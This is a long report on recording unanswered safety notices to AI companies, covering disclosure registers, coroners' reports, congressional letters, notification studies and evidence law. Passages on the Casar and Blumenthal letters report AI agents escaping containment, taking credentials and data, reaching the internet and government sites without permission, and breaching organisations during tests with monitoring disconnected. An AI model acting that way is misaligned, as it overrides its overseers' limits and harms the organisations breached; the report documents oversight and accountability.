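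In mid-September 2026, the Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories* list contained 697 entries. Each gave an identifier, the date of the report, the deadline, and either the finder's name or "Anonymous". An entry leaves the list when the vendor has dealt with the flaw and the Zero Day Initiative publishes an advisory.

The oldest entry dated from 17 April 2024. Its deadline had passed on 15 August 2024, more than two years earlier, and well over a hundred other entries were also overdue. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that grants extensions only in rare circumstances. The list has no field for an extension, the vendor's last reply or the date of the last check, so a reader can't tell whether the vendor is late, the two sides have agreed on more time, or the programme has a backlog of advisories to write. *ZDI Vulnerability Disclosures Rise in First Half of 2018* (Kerner, 2018)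 reported that the programme issued only 23 advisories in that period for flaws that vendors had failed to fix in time.

### SaferProducts.gov and the right of reply

Unlike those two lists, SaferProducts.gov has a space for the company to give its side. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission set up this public database of harm from consumer products under its own rule, which took effect in January 2011.

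Suppose someone reports on Monday 14 September 2026 that a toaster caught fire. Where practicable, the CPSC has until 21 September, five business days later, to send the report to the manufacturer. If it sends the report that day, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publication of reports of harm* (2026) requires it to publish a qualifying report by 5 October, the tenth business day after sending it. The CPSC publishes the manufacturer's comment at the same time if the manufacturer wants it published and submits it early enough for staff to review.

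A manufacturer usually can't delay a report's publication by objecting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if the manufacturer claims in time that part of the report is confidential and the commission hasn't decided by the tenth day, the commission publishes the report with that part blacked out. The commission can also review reports and comments for material inaccuracies on its own initiative.

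A missing comment doesn't show that the manufacturer stayed silent, because the CPSC lets companies comment at any time and choose whether to make the comment public. Each comment submitted through the website also takes an estimated 117 minutes, according to PolicyRisk's *Keep Reporting Faulty Toasters*, so a company with hundreds of reports would need staff for the job.

The CPSC doesn't publish anonymous reports. This protects companies from made-up complaints by competitors, but a similar rule for AI would exclude reports from employees who are afraid to give their names. A register could instead let a trusted third party confirm the sender's identity and withhold the name from everyone else.

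### Coroners' reports and the list of non-responders

The closest official model for a register of missing replies is the system of coroners' reports in England and Wales. A coroner who finds a continuing risk of other deaths while investigating a death, and thinks someone should act, must report the risk to a person or organisation that may be able to reduce it. According to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the recipient must reply within 56 days unless the coroner allows more time. A bare acknowledgement doesn't count as a reply, because the recipient has to describe the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why they propose none.

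The coroner can't withdraw the report later, even if she realises she misunderstood something. A recipient that disagrees explains why in its reply, which the Chief Coroner normally publishes. However, the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* warns that responses which try to challenge a coroner's decisions may not be published, which weakens this right of reply.

The Chief Coroner's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022) states that coroners have no power to punish a missing reply. Since the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner has instead named non-responders twice a year. The list, *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), gives the recipient, the date of the report and the date the reply was due, after coroners' offices confirm that they have received nothing. One recipient is Quora, a question-and-answer website. The list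 dates the report to Quora 5 May 2024 and the reply deadline 6 June, only 32 days later, so one of the dates may be wrong.

The first list covered 46 reports with replies due in 2024. Bevan Brittan's *Non-responses to prevention of future deaths (PFD) reports* gives this as 15%, but 46 is about 7% of the 681 reports issued that year. Independent counts of published replies suggest a much larger gap. Prager and Smith (2025), in *Prevention of Future Death Reports*, cite an outside tracker that found 1,520 reports with no published response. Three other sources break the figures down by recipient: InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial tracker; Richards (2024), in *Deaths in the NHS*; and *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of deaths involving blood thinners.

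| Recipient | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HM Prison and Probation Service | 78% (166 reports) | InquestIQ |
| NHS England | 62% (507 reports) | InquestIQ |
| Department of Health and Social Care | 60% (803 reports) | InquestIQ |
| Ambulance services | From 35% (London) to 67% (Yorkshire and South East Coast) | Richards |
| NHS bodies, blood-thinner deaths | 51% (118 reports) | *Deaths from cardiovascular disease* |
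| Private companies, blood-thinner deaths | 25% (4 reports) | *Deaths from cardiovascular disease* |

The difference between 7% and at least 40% probably comes mostly from what people counted. InquestIQ warns that its rates may miss replies sent privately to the coroner. The official list includes only cases that a coroner's office has confirmed, so it may be incomplete. "No published reply" and "no reply received" are different findings, and a register should specify which one it records.

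A reply can also meet the deadline without helping anyone, and a register that recorded only reply dates would not show this. A 2023 study by Baker and colleagues, summarised in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, examined 210 replies to reports on mental health deaths. It found generic answers that ignored the coroner's concerns, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, and attempts to blame other organisations.

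Naming organisations seems to prompt late replies. Bolt Burdon Kemp, a law firm, describes an influx of replies by March 2025, after the first list came out, although the next list in June still named 41 organisations. The section for 2024 had shrunk from 46 reports to 25 by the June 2026 edition. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Death Report Publication Process Flowchart* (2026) provides for removing each entry when a reply arrives. This is a problem because a hospital that answered a year late then looks the same as one that answered on time, and nobody can work out from the list how often each organisation misses its deadline.

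### Records of what AI companies answered

The closest AI examples record answers to researchers' questions, not to safety warnings. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies that had signed voluntary AI agreements what they had done to keep their promises. The Brennan Center (2025) published the e-mails, and their dates are enough to build a small register.

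| Company | Date of answer | Day | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 18 December | 0 | A link to its earlier update on elections |
| Arm | 16 January | 29 | A one-paragraph statement |
| Google | 17 January | 30 | Updates under numbered commitments |
| Amazon | 28 January | 41 | A general statement of several paragraphs |

The order in which the companies replied was nearly the reverse of how useful their replies were. ElevenLabs replied in less than three hours, but its answer added only a link. Google replied a day late, but its reply was the most usable because it followed the numbering of the commitments, as the request had asked.

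The Brennan Center's request also gave the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", although the 16th was a Thursday. Arm asked on 9 January which day was right, and the Brennan Center apologised and confirmed the 16th. A fair register would include that correction and wouldn't give much weight to Google's one day.

An Amazon employee explained the company's twelve-day delay on 23 January, writing that staff absences had held up the answer and promising it by the following Tuesday. Amazon met that deadline. She also believed that a colleague had replied earlier, but the published thread contains no such message. If the colleague did reply, Amazon's first acknowledgement came earlier than the file shows.

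The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a regular index comparing the safety practices of AI companies. It sends the companies a survey and prints some of their answers beside its own research. An edition with material up to October 2025 quotes survey answers on incident response from OpenAI and from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, but none from the other six companies. Those companies may have ignored the survey, skipped the question, or given an answer that the institute didn't quote. Three columns recording whether each company received the survey, returned it and answered the question would show which of these happened.

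The index also uses the entry "No information found" to record that a search turned up nothing, which is easy to mistake for a missing reply. OpenAI has this entry under frameworks for reporting serious incidents, although its survey answer describes formal response plans for AI safety incidents. A response plan isn't a reporting framework, but the example shows how much a public search can miss. The survey answers may instead overstate what companies do, because they are the companies' own accounts.

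### Weaknesses and remedies

The keeper of a register can make any company look unresponsive by choosing which notices to list. If she writes to a company ten times, gets eight answers and lists only the other two notices, her register is misleading even though every entry is true. She can prevent this by entering each notice on the day she sends it, before she knows the outcome, and numbering the entries consecutively so that gaps show. Project Zero's practice of listing reports within about a week has much the same effect. She should also publish totals, since a company that receives a hundred notices will probably leave more unanswered than one that receives three.

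Companies need a chance to correct an entry before it appears. Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) reports that the first list of non-responders named at least one organisation that had in fact replied. The register's keeper can send the company its entry, allow ten business days for a reply, as SaferProducts.gov does, and print any answer in full or link to it. The company shouldn't be able to veto the entry. If the company doesn't answer this message either, the register can record a second unanswered request with its own date.

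An out-of-date status can mislead readers as badly as a wrong one. According to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), the Chief Coroner's annual report counted 16 reports from 2024 with replies outstanding, fewer than the public list still contains. The two counts may use different rules, but the list doesn't show when each entry was last checked, which would help readers decide whether that explains the difference. The Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* handled this better. It named organisations that had missed the deadline "at 1 May 2012" and left out those that had sent an interim reply or had an extension. A private person keeping a register could check every open entry once a month and mark any that she has stopped checking. She should keep answered entries and include the date of each answer.

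A dated register may expose the sender, because an exact date can identify her as easily as a job description can. The register's keeper can publish only the month, combine several similar notices into one line, or delay publication until more people could have known about the concern. An outside lawyer or coordinator can keep the exact dates in case someone disputes an entry.

Finally, an entry may reveal the fault. The Chief Coroner usually removes details that could help someone cause a death, such as the name of a new substance, the amount taken or the websites used. Coroners are advised to leave such details out of their reports if the recipient can understand the concern without them. An AI register can likewise omit the prompt, but readers may then be unable to judge whether a reply dealt with the concern. The sender can reduce this problem by including in the public entry a hash of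 the full notice, made with a random value. When the company has fixed the fault, she releases the text, and anyone can check that it is the one she recorded.

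## What a recorded silence shows

A register can show that no substantive response had arrived by a certain date. The dates alone don't show that the concern was right or that the company chose to disregard it, though people who cite such an entry usually want to prove one or the other.

### A report that waited 48 days

On 29 May 2025, a security researcher who goes by requilence sent an encrypted e-mail to OpenAI's disclosure address about a flaw that seemed to show people chat responses meant for other users. An automatic reply arrived the same day, but no person replied, even after the researcher sent a reminder on 10 June (day 12). The researcher had avoided OpenAI's bug bounty program on Bugcrowd, believing that its terms would forbid any public discussion of the flaw, even after a fix.

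CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period ended on 13 July. On 15 July the researcher posted a warning on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that described the danger but not how to reproduce it. OpenAI's security team wrote back the next morning.

According to OpenAI, nobody's chats had leaked. The researcher had been giving a speech-to-text model recordings close to its limit of 1,500 seconds. When a recording exceeded certain limits, a bug reduced it to an empty query without producing an error message. The model then generated a random token (a word or part of a word) and kept adding tokens that fitted the preceding ones until the text was complete. OpenAI said a fix was already live.

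The mistake was understandable. The texts were coherent and in several languages, and one was a detailed financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off, it answered that it didn't have the company's figures. The researcher took this as proof that the report came from somebody else's session. But a model that declines to give figures when asked can still invent them when it has nothing to work from. The researcher later found that most of the numbers were suspiciously round and didn't match public filings. Without that check, the only evidence against a leak would have been OpenAI's word. The researcher apologised and added the explanation to the original post.

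The record proves that OpenAI sent no human reply for 48 days, 36 of them after a reminder. It doesn't prove that there was a leak or that OpenAI did nothing in those weeks. The researcher's post described the flaw as unpatched, but the fix was live by the time OpenAI wrote, and the date it went live isn't public.

There was still a real fault, because a transcription tool was returning invented text instead of an error. A register that allowed only "valid" or "invalid" would therefore misdescribe this report. An accurate register would have separate entries for what the researcher saw (confirmed) and the theory about other users' chats (withdrawn). Although the alarming part of the report was wrong, OpenAI's delay also did some damage, since a human reply in June could have corrected the mistake before thousands of programmers had a chance to read it.

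The same caution applies to the public record in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance* (AIM-Nelson, 2026). The paper claims that Anthropic sent no substantive reply for 94 days, but the account is one-sided, and no outside party appears to have checked it.

### Recording a partial answer

Recipients often answer some points and not others. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 other members of the House wrote to Sam Altman about the attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident and to answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August. The letter is an inquiry rather than a safety notice, but the numbering makes it a good example of how to record a partial answer.

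OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and didn't include the logs. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told the lawmakers it was developing ways to shut down AI systems automatically, would monitor its agents' actions more closely, and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests.

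Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed nine matters he considered unanswered. He didn't number them, so the table matches each one to the most similar question in the first letter. The last column gives the status each matter might have in a careful register.

| Question | Subject | What OpenAI supplied, by Casar's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1h | What happened to the credentials and data that the models took | Nothing | Unanswered |
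| 4 | How often models reached the internet without permission | A footnote mentioning "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June, with no count | Partly answered |
| 7 | Steps to prevent a repeat, and whether OpenAI will guarantee them before pursuing self-improving AI | Nothing on the guarantee or on self-improving AI | Partly answered |
| 8d | Earlier tests in which monitoring had been disconnected | No description, confirmation or denial | Unanswered |
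| 11 | How OpenAI had classified the models' risks, and whether the required safeguards were in place | Nothing | Unanswered |
| 12d | The task prompt and scoring incentives | Descriptions in two reports, but not the originals | Partly answered |
| 13 | How often internal models had overstepped their limits in the past year, and whom OpenAI told | Nothing | Unanswered |
| 18b | Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | Nothing, and METR treats the wider pattern as an open question | Unanswered |
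| 21b | Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or other agencies | No agency named | Unclear |

Question 7 counts as partly answered because the measures Reuters describes are steps to prevent a repeat. Casar's complaint concerns the rest of the question. Question 21b counts as unclear because a reply that names no agency could mean that OpenAI informed none or that it skipped the question. A short follow-up ("Did you inform any agency, yes or no?") would settle it.

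The table relies on Rep. Casar's assessment of the answers to his own questions, and he may have judged them harshly. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) links to the companies' replies, so anyone keeping a register can check each status against the original.

Casar introduced his list of unanswered questions with "These include", so it may be incomplete, and OpenAI may not have answered all of the other 14. A percentage would mean little because the 23 questions contain 33 lettered parts, several of which combine two questions. Question 1h, for example, covers both how long the models were loose and what data they took. A company can answer the easier half and claim to have dealt with the whole question, so putting only one question under each number gives the sender a clearer record.

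Three sources describe the missing logs differently. Reuters wrote that OpenAI "did not include" a log, The Next Web wrote in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) that the company declined to hand the logs over, and Casar wrote of "unwillingness". Reuters' wording is the safest unless the reply contains a refusal. The Next Web also dates the reply to 2 September, citing Casar's office, but Casar's letter twice gives 31 August. A register should use the letter's date.

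Given the footnote about May and June, "OpenAI gave an incomplete answer" is also more accurate than Pat Ryan's claim that the company refused to say whether it knew of similar incidents.

Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter on the same day, about three incidents in which its models had breached other organisations during tests. Anthropic answered on 24 August, a week before OpenAI. Casar (2026) replied, complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered a majority of the questions. One was whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular, a testing firm, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He repeated this question in full, gave its number, and explained that it mattered more now because OpenAI had since admitted that one of its teams had noticed warning signs in May. Repeating a question in full is a better reminder than a general complaint, because the recipient can answer it without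 looking up the first letter.

### After the September deadlines

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full. If OpenAI answered his second letter, its answer doesn't appear to have become public by early December 2026. The six misalignment reports OpenAI published a day after the deadline may partly answer question 13, but the company wrote them for the public, and they don't follow the letter's questions. The register should list them on a separate line as a related publication, so that readers know OpenAI released something relevant but don't mistake it for a reply.

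Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, also wrote to Altman in a letter dated 9 September, asking seven questions and requesting answers by 24 September (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and of the websites they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see in their review, and when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches.

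No answer to this letter seems to be public either. On 30 September, six days after his deadline, Blumenthal took part in a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary safety pledge as unenforceable, but does not mention a reply from OpenAI. This is weak evidence that there was no reply, since a senator can receive a private answer and have no reason to mention it. The entry for both letters should therefore be "no published answer found by 1 December 2026". Only the two lawmakers or OpenAI could confirm that no reply was received.

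OpenAI had received many such letters. According to WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026), Blumenthal had also joined members of a Senate subcommittee in asking the company for documents by 1 October. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote separately. According to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), when reporters asked about the inquiries, a spokesman said the company had "published a detailed report on what happened". That report came out on 26 August, before Blumenthal wrote, so it could not have addressed his questions about the review or the model that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI may still have considered it an adequate answer to everybody.

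On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* on another letter, in which twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists. A new letter needs its own entry, with its own questions and date. It doesn't show that the company had left the earlier letters unanswered.

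### How often large-scale warnings get through

Security researchers have sent thousands of correct warnings at once and measured what happened. The main studies are old and concern websites and networks, but they give some idea of how often warnings go unanswered.

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network operators about problems such as industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied the recipient, length and language of the message, and sent no notice to a control group. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, raising the share that took some action by about 11 percentage points over the control group. Most contacts still did nothing, many repairs were only partial, and repeated notices didn't lead to more repairs.

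In the same year, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues published *Hey, You Have a Problem*, a study of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. They sent 35,832 reports through several channels, including e-mail addresses and intermediaries. Only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%, reached their recipients. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable.

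Multiplying the two rates (0.058 × 0.40) suggests that someone read and acted on roughly 2.3% of the reports. Yet about a quarter of the sites had become safe by the end. Most of those repairs probably had other causes, such as routine software updates, which fits the researchers' finding that their campaign raised the repair rate only marginally. A sender also can't assume that her notice caused a repair just because the repair came after it.

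Stock and several of the same colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 domains in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018). Spam filters stopped some messages, and some recipients didn't trust the ones that arrived. Other recipients knew about the flaw but hesitated to fix it. The researchers also tried telephone calls and social media, but neither seemed more promising.

These researchers had tested the sites before writing, so their warnings were nearly all correct, yet most had no effect. It would have been wrong to treat the silence as a sign that the flaws weren't real. The rates don't transfer well to AI developers. A small business may have nobody who reads security mail, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish addresses for reports and employ people to read them. But a website owner can often install an existing patch in minutes, while a developer may have to retrain a model.

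Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI developers. Such an experiment would need a set of confirmed flaws, several companies, and notices that differ in one respect at a time, such as length or channel. Leaving a dangerous flaw unreported to create a control group would be unethical, but researchers could vary the wording of notices about minor flaws.

### What silence does to the odds

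Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI safety notices.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 notices and 20% of them, or 200, describe a real problem. Half of the valid notices get no substantive response, and so do 70% of the invalid ones. That makes 100 unanswered valid notices and 560 unanswered invalid ones. Of the 660 unanswered notices, 100 are valid, which is about 15%. In symbols:

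P(valid | silence) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.15

On these assumptions, silence lowers the probability that a concern is valid from 20% to 15%, and a response raises it to about 29% (100 of 340), before anyone reads it.

The direction depends on which kind of notice is more likely to go unanswered:

| Valid notices unanswered | Invalid notices unanswered | Probability of being valid after silence |
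|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 50% | 26% |

The first row fits a company whose staff answer promising reports and skip the rest. The last row could fit a company whose staff can reject a bad report in a minute with a standard message, but send a good one to engineers and lawyers without making anyone responsible for replying to the sender. The same company might fit different rows at different times. Three days after a notice arrives, valid reports may be the unanswered ones because somebody is investigating them. After three months, most of those investigations should have produced a reply.

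If many notices never reach a reader, silence is even weaker evidence that a notice is invalid. Suppose 60% of all notices get filtered out or misdirected, and the original rates apply to the rest. Then 80% of valid notices and 88% of invalid ones go unanswered, and silence lowers the probability that a notice is valid only from 20% to about 19%.

The starting figure doesn't affect whether silence raises or lowers the estimate, but it strongly affects the conclusion. If a notice includes logs and a test that works every time, a reader might reasonably start at 80%. Silence at the original rates would lower that to 74%, which is still a strong case. For most notices, a reader would learn more from spending an hour repeating the test than from waiting months for the company to reply.

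It is also wrong to apply the formula again for every unanswered reminder, because the silences are not independent evidence. If a spam filter caught the first message, it probably caught the nine reminders too, so they add almost no evidence. Treating all ten silences as independent would lower the probability from 20% to below 1%. An unanswered reminder sent through a different channel adds more evidence, because the same filter is less likely to have caught it.

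The dates prove that a company was slow to answer a particular notice, but it is harder to establish that the company is usually slow. If a company answers 95% of its notices, the only people complaining may be those who sent the other 5%.

### Rival explanations

A sender who has documented that no reply came can often narrow down why. The report may have stalled inside the company, or the cause may lie on the sender's side.

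| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The notice never arrived | A bounce message, or no answer to a harmless test message |
| It reached the wrong team | A second channel answers, or an employee redirects the sender |
| The company replied and the sender missed it | A message in quarantine, or a reply to an old address |
| It is waiting in a queue | Other people who wrote in the same weeks are waiting too |
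| Staff couldn't understand or reproduce it | A stranger who follows the notice fails as well |
| Staff closed it without writing | A ticket marked as closed, or an earlier report of the same fault |
| Staff are working on it or have fixed it | The fault becomes rarer or stops when the sender tests again |
| Somebody decided not to reply | Internal messages, or testimony from a person who saw the decision |

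To narrow down the explanations, the pharmacist could send a harmless test message to the same safety address, asking only whether it is the right place for reports about medical advice. If an employee answers the next day, the mailbox works and somebody reads it, so the first and fourth explanations become less likely. If nobody answers, the content of her original notice probably isn't the problem.

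Senders can look for the cause of a missing reply by asking whether others who wrote to the same address got one. If ten people wrote in March and none has heard back, the most likely cause is the mailbox or the people who run it. If nine have had answers, the tenth may find the cause in her own notice or her spam folder.

Large organisations also choose poor channels. In September 2026 OpenAI had to tell the Australian government that its models had accessed government websites without permission in June. It e-mailed a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), and later apologised for how it had handled its response. If no official had answered, OpenAI could truthfully have recorded a notice without a reply. An outsider could have learned very little from that silence about how seriously Australia takes a breach of its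 websites, because the staff who handle breaches might never have seen the message.

A new test can reveal an unannounced fix, but not what caused it. The fault may have disappeared because of the notice, somebody else's report, or a routine update that happened to remove it. The sender should record the date she last saw the fault and the date she first failed to find it, and claim nothing beyond that.

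A quick reply after publication also doesn't show whether anyone had already read the report. OpenAI answered requilence within a day of the Hacker News post, after seven weeks in which no person had replied. Publication probably prompted the reply, but the security team may have first learned of the report from the post, or someone may have read it in June and put it aside. The ticket's history would show which, if it recorded when an employee first opened the message.

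The last explanation in the table, a decision not to reply, is the hardest for an outsider to prove. A sender can strengthen the case by ruling out the other explanations, for instance by getting a named employee to confirm that the right team has the notice, and then recording that the promised answer never came. Shane Jones had similar evidence when Microsoft's legal department did not send the explanation his manager had promised.

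Subpoenas or sworn testimony may eventually show how OpenAI handled the letters it received. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed the company over incidents involving its models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. In Washington, Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026) quotes Casar as saying in November that the heads of AI companies should testify under oath. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. A committee could then ask for OpenAI's internal messages about the August and September letters and learn whether staff had drafted answers, overlooked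 the questions, or decided not to answer.

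## What an unanswered notice changes in law

A company that gets a letter from a stranger usually has no legal duty to answer it unless a contract or statute requires a reply, as some whistleblowing laws do by setting deadlines for feedback. But if somebody is later hurt, the letter can help prove what the company knew beforehand, whether or not anyone replied.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

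A person has actual knowledge of a fact if she is aware of it. She has constructive knowledge if the law treats her as aware of it because a reasonable person in her position would have found out. Under Section 19 of California's Civil Code, for example, anyone who knows enough to make a prudent person inquire has constructive notice of whatever the inquiry would have revealed.

Under section 2332 of the same code, what an employee learns and ought to pass on generally counts as known to the employer, and many other legal systems have a similar rule. If someone at Tern's maker reads the notice about unwanted invitations and forgets to forward it, the law probably still treats the company as knowing about the fault. If only a spam filter has processed the message, nobody has actual knowledge. But a company that publishes a safety address and never checks the mailbox can hardly argue that it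 had no way of finding out.

How much an unanswered notice matters depends on the legal claim. In negligence, the injured person must show that the company owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would do, and so caused her harm. A notice helps her case because it makes the harm foreseeable, and she normally needs to show only constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known of the risk. The company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its rivals also ignore such notices. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Reading safety notices also costs a company little, although repairing a model may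 be expensive.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company should have told people about a risk. In California, a strict liability claim depends on whether the risk was known or knowable with the science of the time, and a negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned about it. A notice with a repeatable test supports both claims because it shows that someone with an ordinary account could find the problem.

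To win punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation, a victim in California must usually prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded other people's safety. Constructive knowledge is not enough. Section 3294 of the Civil Code also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company personally took part in the conduct or approved it. An e-mail to a support address is weak evidence of that. The e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives about monitoring would be far stronger.

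### A stalking victim's notice to OpenAI

A notice is central to *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint that the law firm Edelson PC filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account a day later and apologised.

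The complaint says that on 13 November his former girlfriend wrote to OpenAI's trust and safety address and its support address. She named him as her stalker, said he was using ChatGPT to produce psychological reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues, and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. Someone signing as "Jomar" replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. In a register, this would be an acknowledgement by a person with no substantive response. The man's messages turned into threats, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

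Edelson PC pleads both actual and constructive knowledge. Its evidence of actual knowledge is the August flag, the man's rambling e-mails to OpenAI, and Doe's notice. It argues constructive knowledge on the ground that any meaningful review after her notice would have turned up conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". It also cites the notice in its claims for failure to warn and for punitive damages. The punitive claim may be the hardest to support with her e-mail alone, because the only person the complaint identifies as answering it is Jomar, who is unlikely to be a managing agent. Doe also had no access to the chat logs when she sued, so much of the complaint relies on what the man sent her.

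According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. If "the situation" means the stalking, the statement is hard to reconcile with a notice sent five months earlier. But a criminal court had ordered the man's release on 8 April, so OpenAI may have meant the new danger from his release. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. Such an emergency order doesn't decide what OpenAI knew or whether it is liable.

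Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, alleges OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025. Doe can use Jomar's reply to show that her message arrived, but without any reply, Hebert would need other proof that OpenAI received his.

Even a company that knew about a danger may have had no duty to act on it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn. The first argument would be harder to make against Doe, who had given OpenAI the man's name and e-mail address. The second is also open in California, where courts don't usually make one person responsible for another's crimes unless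 there is a special relationship, such as that between therapist and patient. It is unsettled whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, strict product liability claims will fail no matter how many notices the company had received, though negligence claims might survive. On 25 November, the company was still asking the court to dismiss the amended Florida suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

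In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act can shield online services from many claims over what other people post, even after a warning. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the victim of the posts had repeatedly reported them to AOL. It isn't settled whether section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes itself.

A promise can weaken a website's protection under Section 230 from liability for what its users post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted, and an executive told her that the company would take care of it. The appeals court let her pursue a claim based on the promise but not one based on negligence. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a bare acknowledgement, or no reply, to one that promises action.

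### Using a notice as evidence

Suppose the pharmacist's chatbot gives a patient a dangerous dose in June, and the patient sues the developer in a US federal court. His lawyer wants to show the jury the pharmacist's e-mail of 3 March, which said that the chatbot stops giving warnings after forty messages. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. The judge can therefore admit the e-mail to prove that the company had been told about the problem, but generally not to prove that the problem exists. If the company asks, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell the jury not to use the e-mail as evidence that the warnings stop.

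He therefore needs other evidence of the fault itself, such as the pharmacist's testimony, the company's logs or an expert who repeats her test. The notice must also describe much the same danger. A complaint about rude answers wouldn't show that the company knew about a problem with doses. Under Rule 403, the judge can also exclude a notice if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

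The patient must then prove that the company received the e-mail. American courts have long presumed that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived, and some apply the same presumption to e-mail, but the presumption is easy to challenge. In *Lupyan v. Corinthian Colleges* (2014), a woman denied receiving a letter sent by ordinary mail, and her denial was enough to stop a court from ruling against her without a trial. The judges recommended sending important notices by a method that verifies receipt. An automatic reply with a ticket number would probably settle whether the pharmacist's message arrived. If the company disputes her copy, Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify the file as authentic, typically by comparing hashes.

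The pharmacist's register is a set of out-of-court statements too. Rule 803(6) admits records that an organisation makes routinely and at the time of the events, but one person's spreadsheet may not qualify, particularly if she kept it with a lawsuit in mind. She can still testify about what she sent and received, and use the register to refresh her memory. The company's ticket log may be more useful, because Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry in a routinely kept log to prove that something, such as a reply, never happened.

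A company's written reply is easier to use as evidence than its silence, because an employee's statement about a matter within her job counts as the company's own and isn't hearsay when the company's opponent offers it. Rule 407 bars the patient from using a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. California's courts have a similar rule but don't apply it to strict product liability.

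English civil courts are less strict about this. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a judge can admit the pharmacist's e-mail as evidence that the fault exists, and then decides how much weight to give it. The judge may give it very little if the pharmacist could easily have come to court but didn't.

### When silence counts as agreement

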